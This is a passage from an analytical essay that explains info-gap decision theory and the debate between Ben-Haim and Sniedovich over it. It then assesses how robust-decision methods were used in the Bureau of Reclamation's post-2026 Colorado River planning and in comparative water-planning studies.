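An info-gap analysis has three parts, which Ben-Haim (2008) sets out in *Info-Gap Economics*. A model gives the outcome v(a, u) of plan a when the uncertain quantity is u. A requirement r sets the performance threshold. A family of nested sets, U(h), contains the values of u that planners consider at each level of error h, which Ben-Haim calls the horizon of uncertainty. When h is zero, the set usually contains only the best estimate. As h increases, the set grows around that estimate, usually without limit.

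The planners assign no probabilities to the values in a set. Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that this differs from treating the values as equally likely, because a set is compatible with infinitely many probability distributions.

In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) defines two functions that combine these parts. Robustness is the largest error at which the plan still meets the requirement everywhere in the set:

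ĥ(a, r) = max {h : min v(a, u) ≥ r}, taking the minimum over all u in U(h).

If the plan misses the requirement even when the estimate is right, its robustness is zero. Opportuneness deals with pleasant surprises. Planners choose a windfall level w, well above r, and find the smallest error that would make it possible:

β̂(a, w) = min {h : max v(a, u) ≥ w}, taking the maximum over all u in U(h).

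If no error would make the windfall possible, the opportuneness value is infinite. Lower values are better, unlike for robustness, where higher values are better.

### Two plans for one river

Suppose the utility estimates that its river will carry 100 units of water a day in 2060. It allows for a fractional error of up to h in either direction, so U(h) contains every flow from 100(1 − h) to 100(1 + h). If the actual flow is u, plan E yields 100 − 2(100 − u) units of water and plan F yields 80 − 0.8(100 − u). E yields more if the estimate is right, but it loses 2 units for every unit the flow falls short, compared with 0.8 for F.

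Both plans do worst at the lowest flow in the set, where E yields 100 − 200h and F yields 80 − 80h. Setting each yield equal to r and solving for h gives a robustness of (100 − r)/200 for E and (80 − r)/80 for F, or zero if the result is negative.

| Required yield | Robustness of E | Robustness of F |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | **0.05** | 0 |
| 70 | **0.15** | 0.125 |
| 66.7 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.25 | **0.375** |
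| 30 | 0.35 | **0.625** |

If the town needs 70 units, plan E works with a flow up to 15 percent below the estimate, and plan F with a flow up to 12.5 percent below. If the town needs only 50 units, the limits are 25 percent for E and 37.5 percent for F. The preference between the plans reverses at a requirement of about 66.7 units. Ben-Haim proves that, for a class of linear models, such a reversal occurs exactly when the plan with the better predicted outcome is also more sensitive to error.

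Planners who trusted the estimate would choose E however much water the town needed. Info-gap planners have to set the requirement first, or at least check how the ranking changes with it. Ben-Haim expects people to revise their requirement after seeing the robustness figures, which is a reasonable way to learn how much robustness they lose by requiring more. But it also lets a manager who already favours E choose a requirement of 67 instead of 66 to make E rank higher.

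E has the best predicted yield, 100, but its robustness at a requirement of 100 is zero, because any shortfall in the flow takes the yield below 100. F likewise has zero robustness at its predicted yield of 80. Ben-Haim uses this result to argue against optimising on a best estimate, since a plan chosen for its predicted outcome has no margin for error in achieving that outcome. But the robustness is zero because the requirement is set at the full prediction, and E is still the more robust plan at a requirement of 70. The result also assumes that a larger error can always make the outcome worse. This isn't true of desalination, which scores 40 in every future of the original water example and so has infinite robustness at 40.

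Opportuneness favours E in this example. If a yield of 120 would let the utility sell water to a neighbouring town, E could reach it with a flow only 10 percent above the estimate, while F would need a flow 50 percent above it. E is better on both robustness and opportuneness when the utility's own town needs 70, but F is more robust when it needs 50. Ben-Haim says that most people put robustness first and use opportuneness to fine-tune the choice. He also suggests giving up a little robustness, if there is plenty, for a much better chance of a windfall.

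The uncertain quantity can be a probability. Suppose the hydrologists go back to their first figures, 10 percent for the very dry future and 20 percent for the dry one, but distrust the split between the two. At those figures, small works still have the higher expected value, 64 against the reservoir's 62. If the utility requires an expected value of at least 55, small works meet that requirement until the chance of the very dry future reaches 20 percent, and the reservoir meets it until the chance reaches 24 percent. If the utility requires 62, small works have a little room for error and the reservoir has none. Ben-Haim works through a similar case in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, where someone has only a hunch about which of two models is right.

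### The objection that robustness is local

The theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) points out that the calculation searches outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so nothing further away affects the result. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate is probably poor, and the true value may well lie outside the region searched.

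Suppose the river's flow could be anything from 0 to 200. Plan J is adequate only from 80 to 120. Plan K is adequate at every flow except those between 85 and 88, perhaps because its turbines vibrate dangerously there. J's robustness is 0.20 and K's is 0.12, so info-gap planners would choose J. But J fails across four fifths of the range, while K fails across only 1.5 percent of it. Each plan's robustness would be the same if the flow could only run from 79 to 121. Sniedovich proves that, in general, once the range of possible values extends slightly beyond the best plan's safe region, widening the range further doesn't change that plan's robustness.

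J is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the flow follows a bell curve centred on 100. If the standard deviation is 5, J has a more than 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, and K has about a 99.3 percent chance. If it is 20, J's chance falls to 68 percent and K's to 95 percent. The plans are about equal at 10. So J is better only if the estimate is fairly good. Planners who knew their estimate was that good would hardly call their uncertainty severe, which is the point Sniedovich makes when he says that info-gap "cannot have it both ways".

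His own example is an investor who splits a budget between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice puts 60 percent of the money in the first security. If they are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and the robustness almost doubles, from 7.2 to 14.1. As the estimates shift from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the best share for the first security rises from 0 to 100 percent. Someone who regards the estimates as wild guesses has no reason to prefer any one of these answers. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares the method to feeding a rumour into a model and expecting a robust decision.

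Ben-Haim replies that the sets usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined to any neighbourhood. He accepts that changing the best guess will usually change the decision. But nobody has to assume that the guess is correct, because the calculation is meant to find out how wrong it can be. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) adds that confidence is justified only near the estimate when robustness is small, and over a wider area as robustness grows. He leaves the analyst to judge how much robustness is enough.

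This reply is useful for judging how far to trust a single plan. If E still works when the flow is 15 percent below the estimate, that is true however the planners arrived at the estimate. The reply is much less useful for ranking plans, because K's score stays at 0.12 however far the sets expand. A planner who saw only the two scores would not know that K works again when the flow falls below 85.

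Sniedovich suggests repeating the analysis from other estimates, which would expose the problem here. K's robustness is 0.70 at an estimated flow of 50 and 0.41 at 150, while J's is zero at both. Repeating the analysis from enough estimates would be close to the sampling in Robust Decision Making.

### Whether it is a form of maximin

Sniedovich's other main objection is that info-gap is a special case of maximin, the rule of choosing the plan with the best worst outcome, although Ben-Haim's books describe info-gap as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich's proof treats the problem as a game in which the planners choose a plan and an error h together, and nature then picks the worst value of u in U(h). The planners score h if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it does not. Maximin in this game selects the plan with the greatest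 robustness.

In the river example with a requirement of 70, if the planners name E and 0.15, the worst flow allowed is 85, E yields exactly 70, and they score 0.15. If they name E and 0.16, the worst flow allowed is 84, E yields 68, and they score nothing. Their highest possible score with F is 0.125.

Sniedovich's *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* also equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, a long-established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it stops meeting some condition. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) warns against using that radius under severe uncertainty.

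Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable horizon of uncertainty, but he denies that the two are the same for the person choosing. To apply maximin to the yields, planners must say how wrong the estimate could be, whereas info-gap requires them to say how much water they need, which they may know much better.

The two approaches can also lead to different plans. Suppose the planners believe that the flow could fall by up to 30 percent. E's worst yield is then 40 and F's is 56, so maximin selects F. If the town needs 70, neither plan can guarantee it. Info-gap selects E because E delivers 70 at any flow of 85 or more, while F needs a flow of at least 87.5. E therefore gives the town a slightly better chance of having enough water, but a much worse shortage in a severe drought. Choosing E makes sense only if a shortfall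 of 30 units is not much worse than one of 14.

Both men are right about the mathematics, because info-gap is maximin applied to the size of the tolerable error, and it can give a different answer from maximin applied to the yields. Wintle and colleagues (2011), who use info-gap themselves, say that it "generalizes the maximin strategy" (quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, 2011). Ben-Haim agrees that algorithms designed for maximin can often calculate info-gap robustness.

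The proof weakens info-gap's claim to novelty, but it doesn't show that the method gives bad advice. Sniedovich himself doesn't object to maximin over the whole range of possibilities. In *Risk Analysis 101* (2012), he complains that info-gap takes no account of some forty years of progress in robust optimisation, the field that studies such worst-case problems.

### When greater robustness means better odds

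The strongest argument for info-gap is that the more robust plan is sometimes also more likely to succeed, even though nobody knows the probabilities. Ben-Haim calls the theorems that establish this "proxy theorems" because robustness stands in for the probability of meeting the requirement.

The simplest theorem to apply has these main conditions:

- The uncertainty comes down to a single number.
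- For each plan, the outcome never changes direction as that number rises. More water may always help, for example, but it can't help up to a point and then do harm.
- The plan chosen affects neither the true probabilities nor the sets.
- Both plans have a positive, finite robustness, and the sets grow without sudden jumps there.

The river example with plans E and F shows why it works. At a requirement of 70, E succeeds whenever the flow is at least 85, and F whenever it is at least 87.5, so any flow that is enough for F is also enough for E. E's chance of success is therefore at least as high as F's under any probability distribution, and higher if there is any chance of a flow between 85 and 87.5.

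Sniedovich's objection doesn't apply here. Any estimate above 85 leads to the same choice, so a poor estimate doesn't matter. But for the same reason, the planners don't need the estimate or the nested sets. They could reach the same conclusion by comparing 85 with 87.5. The result also shows only which plan is more likely to succeed, and Ben-Haim acknowledges that even the best plan's chance may be very small.

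Ben-Haim applies the theorem to a foraging animal. Its current feeding site reliably supplies 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site may supply 1.1, but that estimate is very uncertain. The animal has an hour left before dark and can move after 0.1 or 0.4 of an hour. Moving early gives the higher predicted total, 1.09 units against 1.06. But if the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night, the new site must supply at least 0.89 an hour if it moves early and only 0.83 if it moves later. The later move is therefore safer, whatever the probability distribution of the new site's supply. If the animal needs more than 1 unit, the early move is safer.

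Ben-Haim suggests that natural selection may favour robust satisficing for this reason, though he notes that real foraging is more complicated than his model. The suggestion has limited relevance to a water utility, which usually aims for more than survival and cares how large a shortage is.

A more general theorem allows the plan to affect the uncertainty. It still requires a single uncertain number that moves the outcome in one direction, and it adds a condition Ben-Haim calls coherence. Roughly, when a change of plan alters the true odds, the sets must change so that the safety margins stay in the same order as the odds. He proves that, given the other conditions, robustness is a proxy for the probability of success if and only if coherence holds.

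Suppose E and F draw on different rivers, each with an estimated flow of 100. E still needs at least 85 and F at least 87.5. If the flows follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 for E's river and 5 for F's, E succeeds with a probability of 77 percent and F with 99 percent. Sets that allow the same fractional error for both rivers rank E first, even though F is more likely to succeed. If the sets for E's river grow four times as fast, F comes first. To rank the plans correctly, the planners need to know which river is more variable and roughly by how much, which is information about probabilities.

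Ben-Haim recognises that it is unclear how anyone could choose coherent sets without knowing the distribution. He answers that agents who happen to use coherent sets will survive more often, so learning or selection will spread their use. This could work for animals that forage every day, or for software that makes thousands of similar purchases. It can't help a utility that builds one reservoir, and it is weak support for any agent whose environment has just changed.

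A problem with many uncertain quantities can still meet the condition of a single uncertain number if only their combined value matters. An investor may face uncertain returns on a hundred assets, for example, but care only about the total. The range of possible totals depends on how she divides her money, though, so she usually needs coherence as well.

Ben-Haim finds that robustness is not usually a proxy for the probability of success when a requirement has both an upper and a lower limit, because moving away from one limit brings the outcome closer to the other. His example is a policymaker who wants to keep economic output from straying too far above or below its potential. Plan J has this problem, since it fails in both droughts and floods. Plan K also breaks the theorems' condition, because it fails at 86 but works again at 84. The theorems therefore don't support ranking J above K,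 and Sniedovich's objection matters most in cases like this.

### The verdict from ecology

Ecologists adopted info-gap theory early and have argued about it at length. Moilanen and colleagues (2006) recommended it as standard practice for planning nature reserves by computer. Hayes, Barry, Hosack and Peters were much more cautious in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), a review of ecological applications. They listed four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in how the sets grow, and ad hoc appeals to what is plausible. They advised ecologists not to use it as a default under severe uncertainty, and to explain in each case why it should give useful answers. Sniedovich, who is not a neutral source, quotes these passages on his web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental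 decision-making* (2008), but the concerns can be judged without relying on him.

The river example has only one uncertain quantity. With two or more, planners must choose how fast the allowed error in each grows relative to the others, and info-gap theory gives no rule for that choice. Suppose that one plan fails if the river's flow is 20 percent below its estimate, and another fails if demand is 10 percent above its estimate. If the sets allow the same percentage error in both quantities, the plans score 0.20 and 0.10. If the planners think demand is easier to predict, and let its error grow only a third as fast, the second plan's score rises to 0.30 and it ranks first.

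Hayes made a related point in a 2011 report, which Sniedovich quotes in *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap*. Analysts may choose info-gap because they are reluctant to specify a probability distribution, and then find that they must still say how plausible different values are, although this requires less information than a full distribution would.

Mark Burgman, an ecologist who co-wrote the reserve study, defended the method on narrower grounds in 2008. He argued that someone eventually has to buy a particular reserve or build a particular fence, and then wants to know how far conditions could depart from the estimate before that reserve or fence became inadequate. Sniedovich replied that published applications had used info-gap to choose among options under severe uncertainty, not just to check one already chosen. In 2014, Burgman and Regan defended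 the theory again, and the statistician David Fox criticised them in *Information-gap decision theory creates a gap in ecological applications*.

Sniedovich is probably right about how ecologists had been using the theory, but Burgman's narrower use is less vulnerable to the objections. If the utility has settled on E and needs 70 units, a robustness of 0.15 means E works at any flow from 85 to 115. The hydrologists can then focus on whether the river might fall below 85.

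## How the methods have performed in water planning

One of the largest applications of these methods so far is the plan for running the Colorado River after 2026. The river supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, releases water to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead supplies Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. The current rules for operating the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), an impact statement by the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, compares possible replacements. The bureau published the draft in January and the final version in July.

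### Why the bureau gave future flows no probabilities

The Bureau of Reclamation used to simulate the reservoirs with an ensemble of possible river flows and report the percentage of runs in which the water fell too low, which it treated as a risk. The draft's appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty, *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), explains why the bureau stopped doing this. Hydrologists expect the river to become drier, but they don't know how much or how fast, and they disagree on how to express that uncertainty as probabilities. The risk percentage can change a great deal with the choice of flows. Planners overlook real dangers if the ensemble is too wet and impose needless cuts if it is too dry.

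The bureau also drew on its own experience. It has invested heavily in forecasting research since 2004, but forecasts have improved only a little, and the river has repeatedly been drier than anything in the earlier record. The bureau now believes that its old risk projections understated the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought. This is good evidence against relying on those projections, but weaker evidence against probabilities in general, because a distribution that gave more weight to dry decades would also have supported stronger protection.

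### Building the 400 traces

The bureau tested its plans against 400 traces, each of which is one possible sequence of river flows. It measures flow in millions of acre-feet a year. One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1,233 cubic metres. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) lists five sources for the traces:

| Source | Traces |
|---|---|
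| Recorded flows from 1988 to 2023, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate models under two emissions pathways | 64 |
| Recorded flows combined with a drying trend and greater variability | 100 |
| Random resampling of a drought from 1576 to 1600 | 50 |
| Older climate-model flows, with wet and dry spells patterned on reconstructions of the distant past | 150 |

The bureau chose the 50 drought traces from a set of 100, and the 150 traces in the last row from a set of 5,600. It described each trace by 13 statistics, such as the average flow in its driest decade. An algorithm then repeatedly added the trace that differed most from those already in the ensemble. This fills gaps in the range of conditions, but it also includes more unusual futures than a random draw would. The share of failures is therefore not a probability, as in the Inland Empire study.

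One step did depend on a judgment of plausibility. Before drawing from the set of 5,600, the bureau removed 996 traces that exceeded its limits for very wet conditions, because it doubted their high flows. It describes no matching limit for very dry conditions. Even without those traces, the ensemble is wetter than the recent past. About half the traces average more than 13.0 million acre-feet a year up to 2060, and nearly three quarters average more than 12.4 million, the river's average for 2000 to 2024. From 2016 to 2025 the river averaged only 12.1 million. If the next few decades resemble the last one, the plans' scores are therefore too optimistic.

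For the draft, the bureau combined each trace with three possible reservoir levels at the start of 2027, which gave 1,200 futures. The final version uses 400.

### Thresholds and robustness scores

The bureau set a performance threshold of 3,500 feet above sea level for Lake Powell. Ten feet lower, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that may not be reliable in prolonged use. The threshold for Lake Mead is 975 feet, which is 25 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating. Specialists helped set thresholds for other concerns, such as fish and air quality. The draft contains over 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability.

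A plan's robustness score for a reservoir is the share of futures in which the water stays above the threshold every month. This is Starr's domain criterion with a strict definition of success. The bureau chose this measure because specialists could set a suitable threshold for each concern, and because it is easy to combine with scenario discovery.

The plans, which the bureau calls alternatives, differ mainly in how much water Lake Powell releases and how far they cut deliveries from Lake Mead in a shortage. No Action would roughly restore pre-2007 practice. Maximum Operational Flexibility started as a proposal from conservation groups. Supply Driven, which reflects talks among the states, would set releases from Lake Powell at 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Its two versions divide delivery cuts either by seniority of water rights or proportionally.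 The bureau added the Preferred Alternative after the draft and modelled it with a representative set of rules.

| Alternative | Largest cut (million acre-feet) | Powell: draft | Powell: final | Mead: draft | Mead: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 25% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25% | 19% | 58% | 62% |
| Supply Driven, by seniority | 2.1 | 24% | 35% | 71% | 69% |
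| Supply Driven, proportional | 2.1 | 24% | 35% | 80% | **81%** |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | – | 58% | – | 72% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82% | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% | **94%** | 79% | 77% |

The final scores cover 2027 to 2039. Maximum Operational Flexibility protects Lake Powell best in both versions, but the proportional form of Supply Driven protects Lake Mead slightly better. Under that form, Lake Powell falls below its threshold in about two thirds of the futures, so a planner who looked only at Lake Mead would choose a plan that puts Lake Powell's dam at risk.

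The scores also changed between January and July. For Lake Powell, Basic Coordination scored just ahead of Supply Driven in the draft but well behind it in the final version. The two most robust plans for Lake Powell kept their places, which suggests that a change of futures is less likely to reverse large differences in score than small ones.

### The flows that would cause failure

To find out what makes each plan fail, the bureau applied PRIM, the box-finding algorithm from scenario discovery, to one flow statistic at a time. The bureau looked for a value that separates futures where the plan fails from futures where it succeeds, and accepted the value if the plan succeeded in about 90 percent of the futures on the success side.

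In the final version, the statistic is the average flow from 2027 to 2036. Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet at least once under Supply Driven if that average is 12.5 million acre-feet or less. The threshold is 11.9 million for Basic Coordination, 10.1 million for the Preferred Alternative, 9.3 million for Enhanced Coordination and 8.1 million for Maximum Operational Flexibility. The river averaged 12.1 million over the ten years to 2025, so a repeat of that decade would probably bring the lake below 3,500 feet under Supply Driven. This finding depends much less on the mix of traces than the robustness scores do.

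The driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet, and the Preferred Alternative becomes vulnerable only at a flow about 14 percent lower. Because no decade on record has been that dry, the bureau calls the plan "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" in the next ten years. The bureau is judging probability from the historical record, although it had turned to these methods partly because flows kept falling outside that record. It also estimates that the decade ending in 2026 will average about 11.5 million acre-feet, a new low, which would reduce the margin to about 12 percent.

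Even the most protective plans do badly if the river becomes very dry. In futures where its flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year up to 2036, Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above its threshold in 87 percent of months, and the Preferred Alternative in 62 percent. Lake Mead is below its threshold in 56 percent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility and in 49 percent under the Preferred Alternative.

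### The August 2026 decision

The Department of the Interior, which oversees the bureau, had intended to adopt rules that would last about 20 years, but the seven states could not agree on any. On August 21, 2026, it instead adopted a ten-year framework, set out in its *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The department expects to write new operating rules every two years until 2036. It will keep them within the limits in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), including cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year for Arizona, California and Nevada. (The 3.6 million in the table includes Mexico.) Lake Powell can release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year.

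The rules for 2027 and 2028 cut deliveries to the three states by 1.25 million acre-feet each year, a sixth of their normal supply. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) reports that Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000.

The department did not choose the plan with the highest robustness scores. For Lake Powell, the Preferred Alternative scores 36 percentage points below Maximum Operational Flexibility. The bureau argues that the Preferred Alternative protects the dams well in conditions like the driest decade on record, with smaller average cuts than the more protective plans. That may be a sensible compromise, but the robustness scores can't show whether the extra protection would have been worth the extra cuts. A break-even calculation like Robalino and Lempert's would help by showing how likely a very dry decade would have to be to justify the larger cuts.

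The plan the bureau simulated also differs somewhat from the one the department adopted. To test the framework, the bureau had to assume particular rules for every year, but in the decision, the department states that it is not adopting the cuts or the division of cuts assumed in that test. Officials may therefore not follow the rules that scored 58 percent.

The framework has signposts, as other adaptive plans do, but it leaves much of the response open. If the bureau expects Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet, officials will consult on what to do. In the simulation, the dam instead releases less water, down to 5 million acre-feet a year. A consultation could produce a better response than a fixed rule, or it could take too long. Officials have had some practice at acting quickly. After the lowest snowpack on record, they cut planned releases from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet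 in 2026 and sent extra water to the lake from a reservoir upstream.

### Criticism and what the analysis settled

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* reports that the draft attracted 18,127 submissions, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. Audubon's *Conservation Groups’ Joint Comment Letter* (2026) warned against a system that "institutionalizes emergency management as a substitute for proactive planning". The letter predates the department's choice of plan, but its objection applies with some force to a framework that leaves most rules to be settled two years at a time. EDF, an environmental group, welcomed the use of methods for deep uncertainty and similarly concluded from the results that temporary crisis measures could not work as a long-term strategy.

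The states' objections were mostly about who should bear the loss, not about the method, so simulating more futures would not settle them. The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years* reports that the downstream states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The upstream states replied that poor snowpack already leaves their users short, and that releases should follow the river's actual supply.

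The analysis did make some options very hard to defend. No Action keeps Lake Powell above its threshold in only 4 percent of futures, and Basic Coordination, which the bureau designed to work without any new agreement, does so in 19 percent. The analysis also helped people design better plans. The bureau put a version of its model online, and by November 2025 it had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. Their work helped shape Maximum Operational Flexibility. But the states had access to the same evidence and still could not agree on a plan.

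### Robust plans against optimal and precautionary ones

None of the Colorado alternatives came from maximising expected value, so the case doesn't show whether a robust plan does better than an optimal one. Robert Lempert and Myles Collins made that comparison in a 2007 paper, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*. They simulated a town that benefits from releasing pollution into a lake. Beyond some unknown level, the pollution turns the lake murky and full of algae, perhaps irreversibly. They compared maximising expected utility, following a precautionary principle, and three versions of robust decision making: giving up some optimal performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, satisficing over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.

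The three robust approaches led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these strategies may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and planners have a wide enough range of options.

Some invented figures show why both conditions matter. Suppose the town gains one point for each unit of pollution and loses 100 points if the lake turns. Its best guess is that the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 60 units. The optimal choice is 40 units, which gains 40 points at no risk. But if the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30 to 50, releasing 40 units has an even chance of ruining the lake and is worth −10 points on average. Releasing 30 units is worth 30 points in either case. By releasing 30 units instead of 40, the town gives up 10 points if its guess is right and is 40 points better off on average if it is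 wrong. If it could choose only between 40 units and a complete ban, avoiding the risk would mean giving up 40 points if its guess is right, rather than 10.

Averaging gives the same answer here, as it did with the three hydrologists. If the town gives equal weight to the two ranges, 40 units are worth 15 points on average and 30 units are still worth 30. The lake study is therefore strong evidence against optimising for one narrow distribution, but it does not show that planners should avoid distributions altogether.

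The choice of test can also determine which plan wins such a comparison. If researchers draw the simulated futures from the distribution that the optimal plan assumes, that plan will have the highest average score by definition. If they judge plans by how many futures meet a threshold, the plan that satisfices in the most futures must win. A simulation can measure how much each plan loses when its assumptions are wrong, but researchers still have to decide how much weight to give those losses.

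### Robust Decision Making against info-gap

Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared Robust Decision Making with info-gap theory in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). They applied both to paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate may have a dangerous threshold and governments can learn about it over time. The methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues attributed the differences to the order of the methods' steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities.

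A year later, Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between the methods in *Robust Decision Making and Info-Gap Decision Theory for water resource system planning*. They used both to compare 20 sets of new infrastructure for London's water supply under uncertain river flows, demand and energy prices. They judged each set on criteria that included reliability, cost, energy use and the flow left in the river. The two methods initially led to different plans. They recommended using the methods together, because the disagreement showed how the details of each can favour particular plans.

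In 2016, Tom Roach and colleagues compared info-gap with robust optimisation, using a water system modelled on part of Sussex in southern England. They used info-gap to rank strategies that people had specified in advance, while robust optimisation used an algorithm to generate new ones. Robust optimisation found cheaper strategies at every level of robustness tested. The researchers attributed info-gap's higher costs to its stricter test of robustness. But the two approaches also produced strategies differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the cost difference came from the test.

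In another 2016 paper, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker compared Robust Decision Making with dynamic adaptive policy pathways on an imaginary stretch of river based on the Rhine delta. They found the methods complementary, because planners can learn what to adapt to from the search for failures, and when and how to adapt from the pathways. They also criticized Robust Decision Making for leaving analysts with many choices and little guidance. Two competent teams using the same model could therefore reach different plans.

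### Measures that rank the same plans differently

After choosing a method, planners still have to choose a measure of robustness. Jonathan Herman and colleagues tested several in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), using a model of four water utilities in the Research Triangle of North Carolina. The utilities have to balance steps such as water restrictions and transfers against cost. The study tested two forms of regret, the usual one and one that compares a plan with its own performance in the expected future. It also tested two forms of satisficing, Starr's domain criterion and a measure like info-gap robustness.

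Their choices led to substantially different plans, and some common measures had undesirable effects on the ranking. Herman and colleagues recommended working carefully with the people affected to set thresholds for several kinds of performance at once. They also advised analysts to search for plans instead of starting from a fixed list, and to test which uncertainties matter instead of assuming they know.

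In *Is robustness really robust?* (2016), Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti studied the operation of Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to keep enough water for farmers downstream without flooding the towns on the shore. They simulated the operator under a range of climate projections, using rules that reflect different attitudes to uncertainty, such as maximin, Hurwicz's compromise and minimax regret. Performance varied considerably from one rule to another. Letting the operator's attitude change after good or bad years also had a strong effect. Analysts who assume the wrong attitude will therefore mispredict how the lake will be run, even if their climate projections are right.

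In a recent example from the Colorado results, the Preferred Alternative has a lower robustness score for Lake Mead than Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72 percent against 77. But in the driest group of futures, it keeps the lake below the threshold for fewer months, 49 percent against 56. A planner who wants to avoid any breach would prefer Maximum Operational Flexibility, while one who wants to limit the time below the threshold in a severe drought would prefer the Preferred Alternative.

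A claim that one plan is "more robust" means little until the analyst names the measure, the threshold and the futures. Planners can report several measures with little extra work once they have run the simulations. The choice of measure doesn't matter if one plan leads on all of them. Otherwise, the disagreement shows which judgment the decision depends on.

### How hard to search for robust plans

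Planners who use an algorithm to search for plans must decide how many futures it should consider. Erin Bartholomew and Jan Kwakkel compared three search methods in a 2020 paper, *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, using the polluted lake as their test case. The first method searched in a single reference future, the second searched separately in several contrasting futures, and the third scored every candidate plan on its robustness across a set of futures.

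Bartholomew and Kwakkel found a trade-off between doing very well in any single future and doing acceptably in many. Searching directly for robust plans addresses this trade-off best but takes far more computing. They considered searching in several futures separately a practical compromise. Searching in four futures, for example, takes less than a tenth of the simulations needed for a set of 50. The compromise depends on choosing futures that differ in ways that matter, so it works best when analysts already know what makes plans fail.

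### Whether the methods change people's decisions

Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the people who use such analyses. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), they asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and much uncertainty. All participants could explore a large set of strategies with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to some as a set of scenarios and to others as a probabilistic forecast.

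Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but participants who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The experiment shows that presentation can change a choice even when people examine similar options, but not that it improves the choice. People who concentrated on the worst cases may have given up too much to avoid unlikely losses if the forecast was well founded, though their caution may have served them well if it was badly wrong. Participants also didn't have to defend the result to farmers, voters or a court, as the officials on the Colorado do.

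Experience with the methods in real planning can't replace laboratory experiments. The Bureau of Reclamation cites steady use of its online tool as a reason to assume that people learned from it, but the number of users doesn't show whether they made better decisions. A stronger test would give different planning teams the same model, randomly assign each team a method, and judge their plans in futures that none of them had seen.

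### The missing evidence on outcomes

Almost all these studies test plans in a computer model, often the same one that helped produce them. The plans for the Colorado and the Thames will run for decades, so nobody can yet compare their long-run results with those of plans made in other ways.

Waiting to see whether Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet until 2036 will provide only limited evidence about the method. Both Supply Driven and the Preferred Alternative will probably keep the lake that high if the river averages 13 million acre-feet a year, and both will probably fail if it averages 9.5 million. Their results are likely to differ only if the average is between about 10.1 and 12.5 million. Even then, the result would come from one river in one decade, and it would be better evidence about the rules officials had followed than about the method behind them.

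On the Colorado, planners relied on risk projections and the reservoirs kept falling, which is evidence that the older approach can fail. But the bureau also began using methods for deep uncertainty in a 2012 study of the basin, and the combined storage of the two lakes later dropped to its lowest level since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. Neither fact is a fair test, because the rules in force were those of 2007, with later additions, and a better plan might also have failed in the drought.

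Researchers could learn more by repeating old decisions. They could use each method to choose rules for the two reservoirs from only the data that planners had in 2007, then simulate those rules with the flows that followed. The results would still depend on a model of the reservoirs, and researchers who know how dry the river became might let that knowledge influence which futures they consider. But the test would use real flows instead of invented ones. Repeating it on many rivers, including some that turned out wetter than expected, would show how often the benefits of caution outweighed its drawbacks.

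## Robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice

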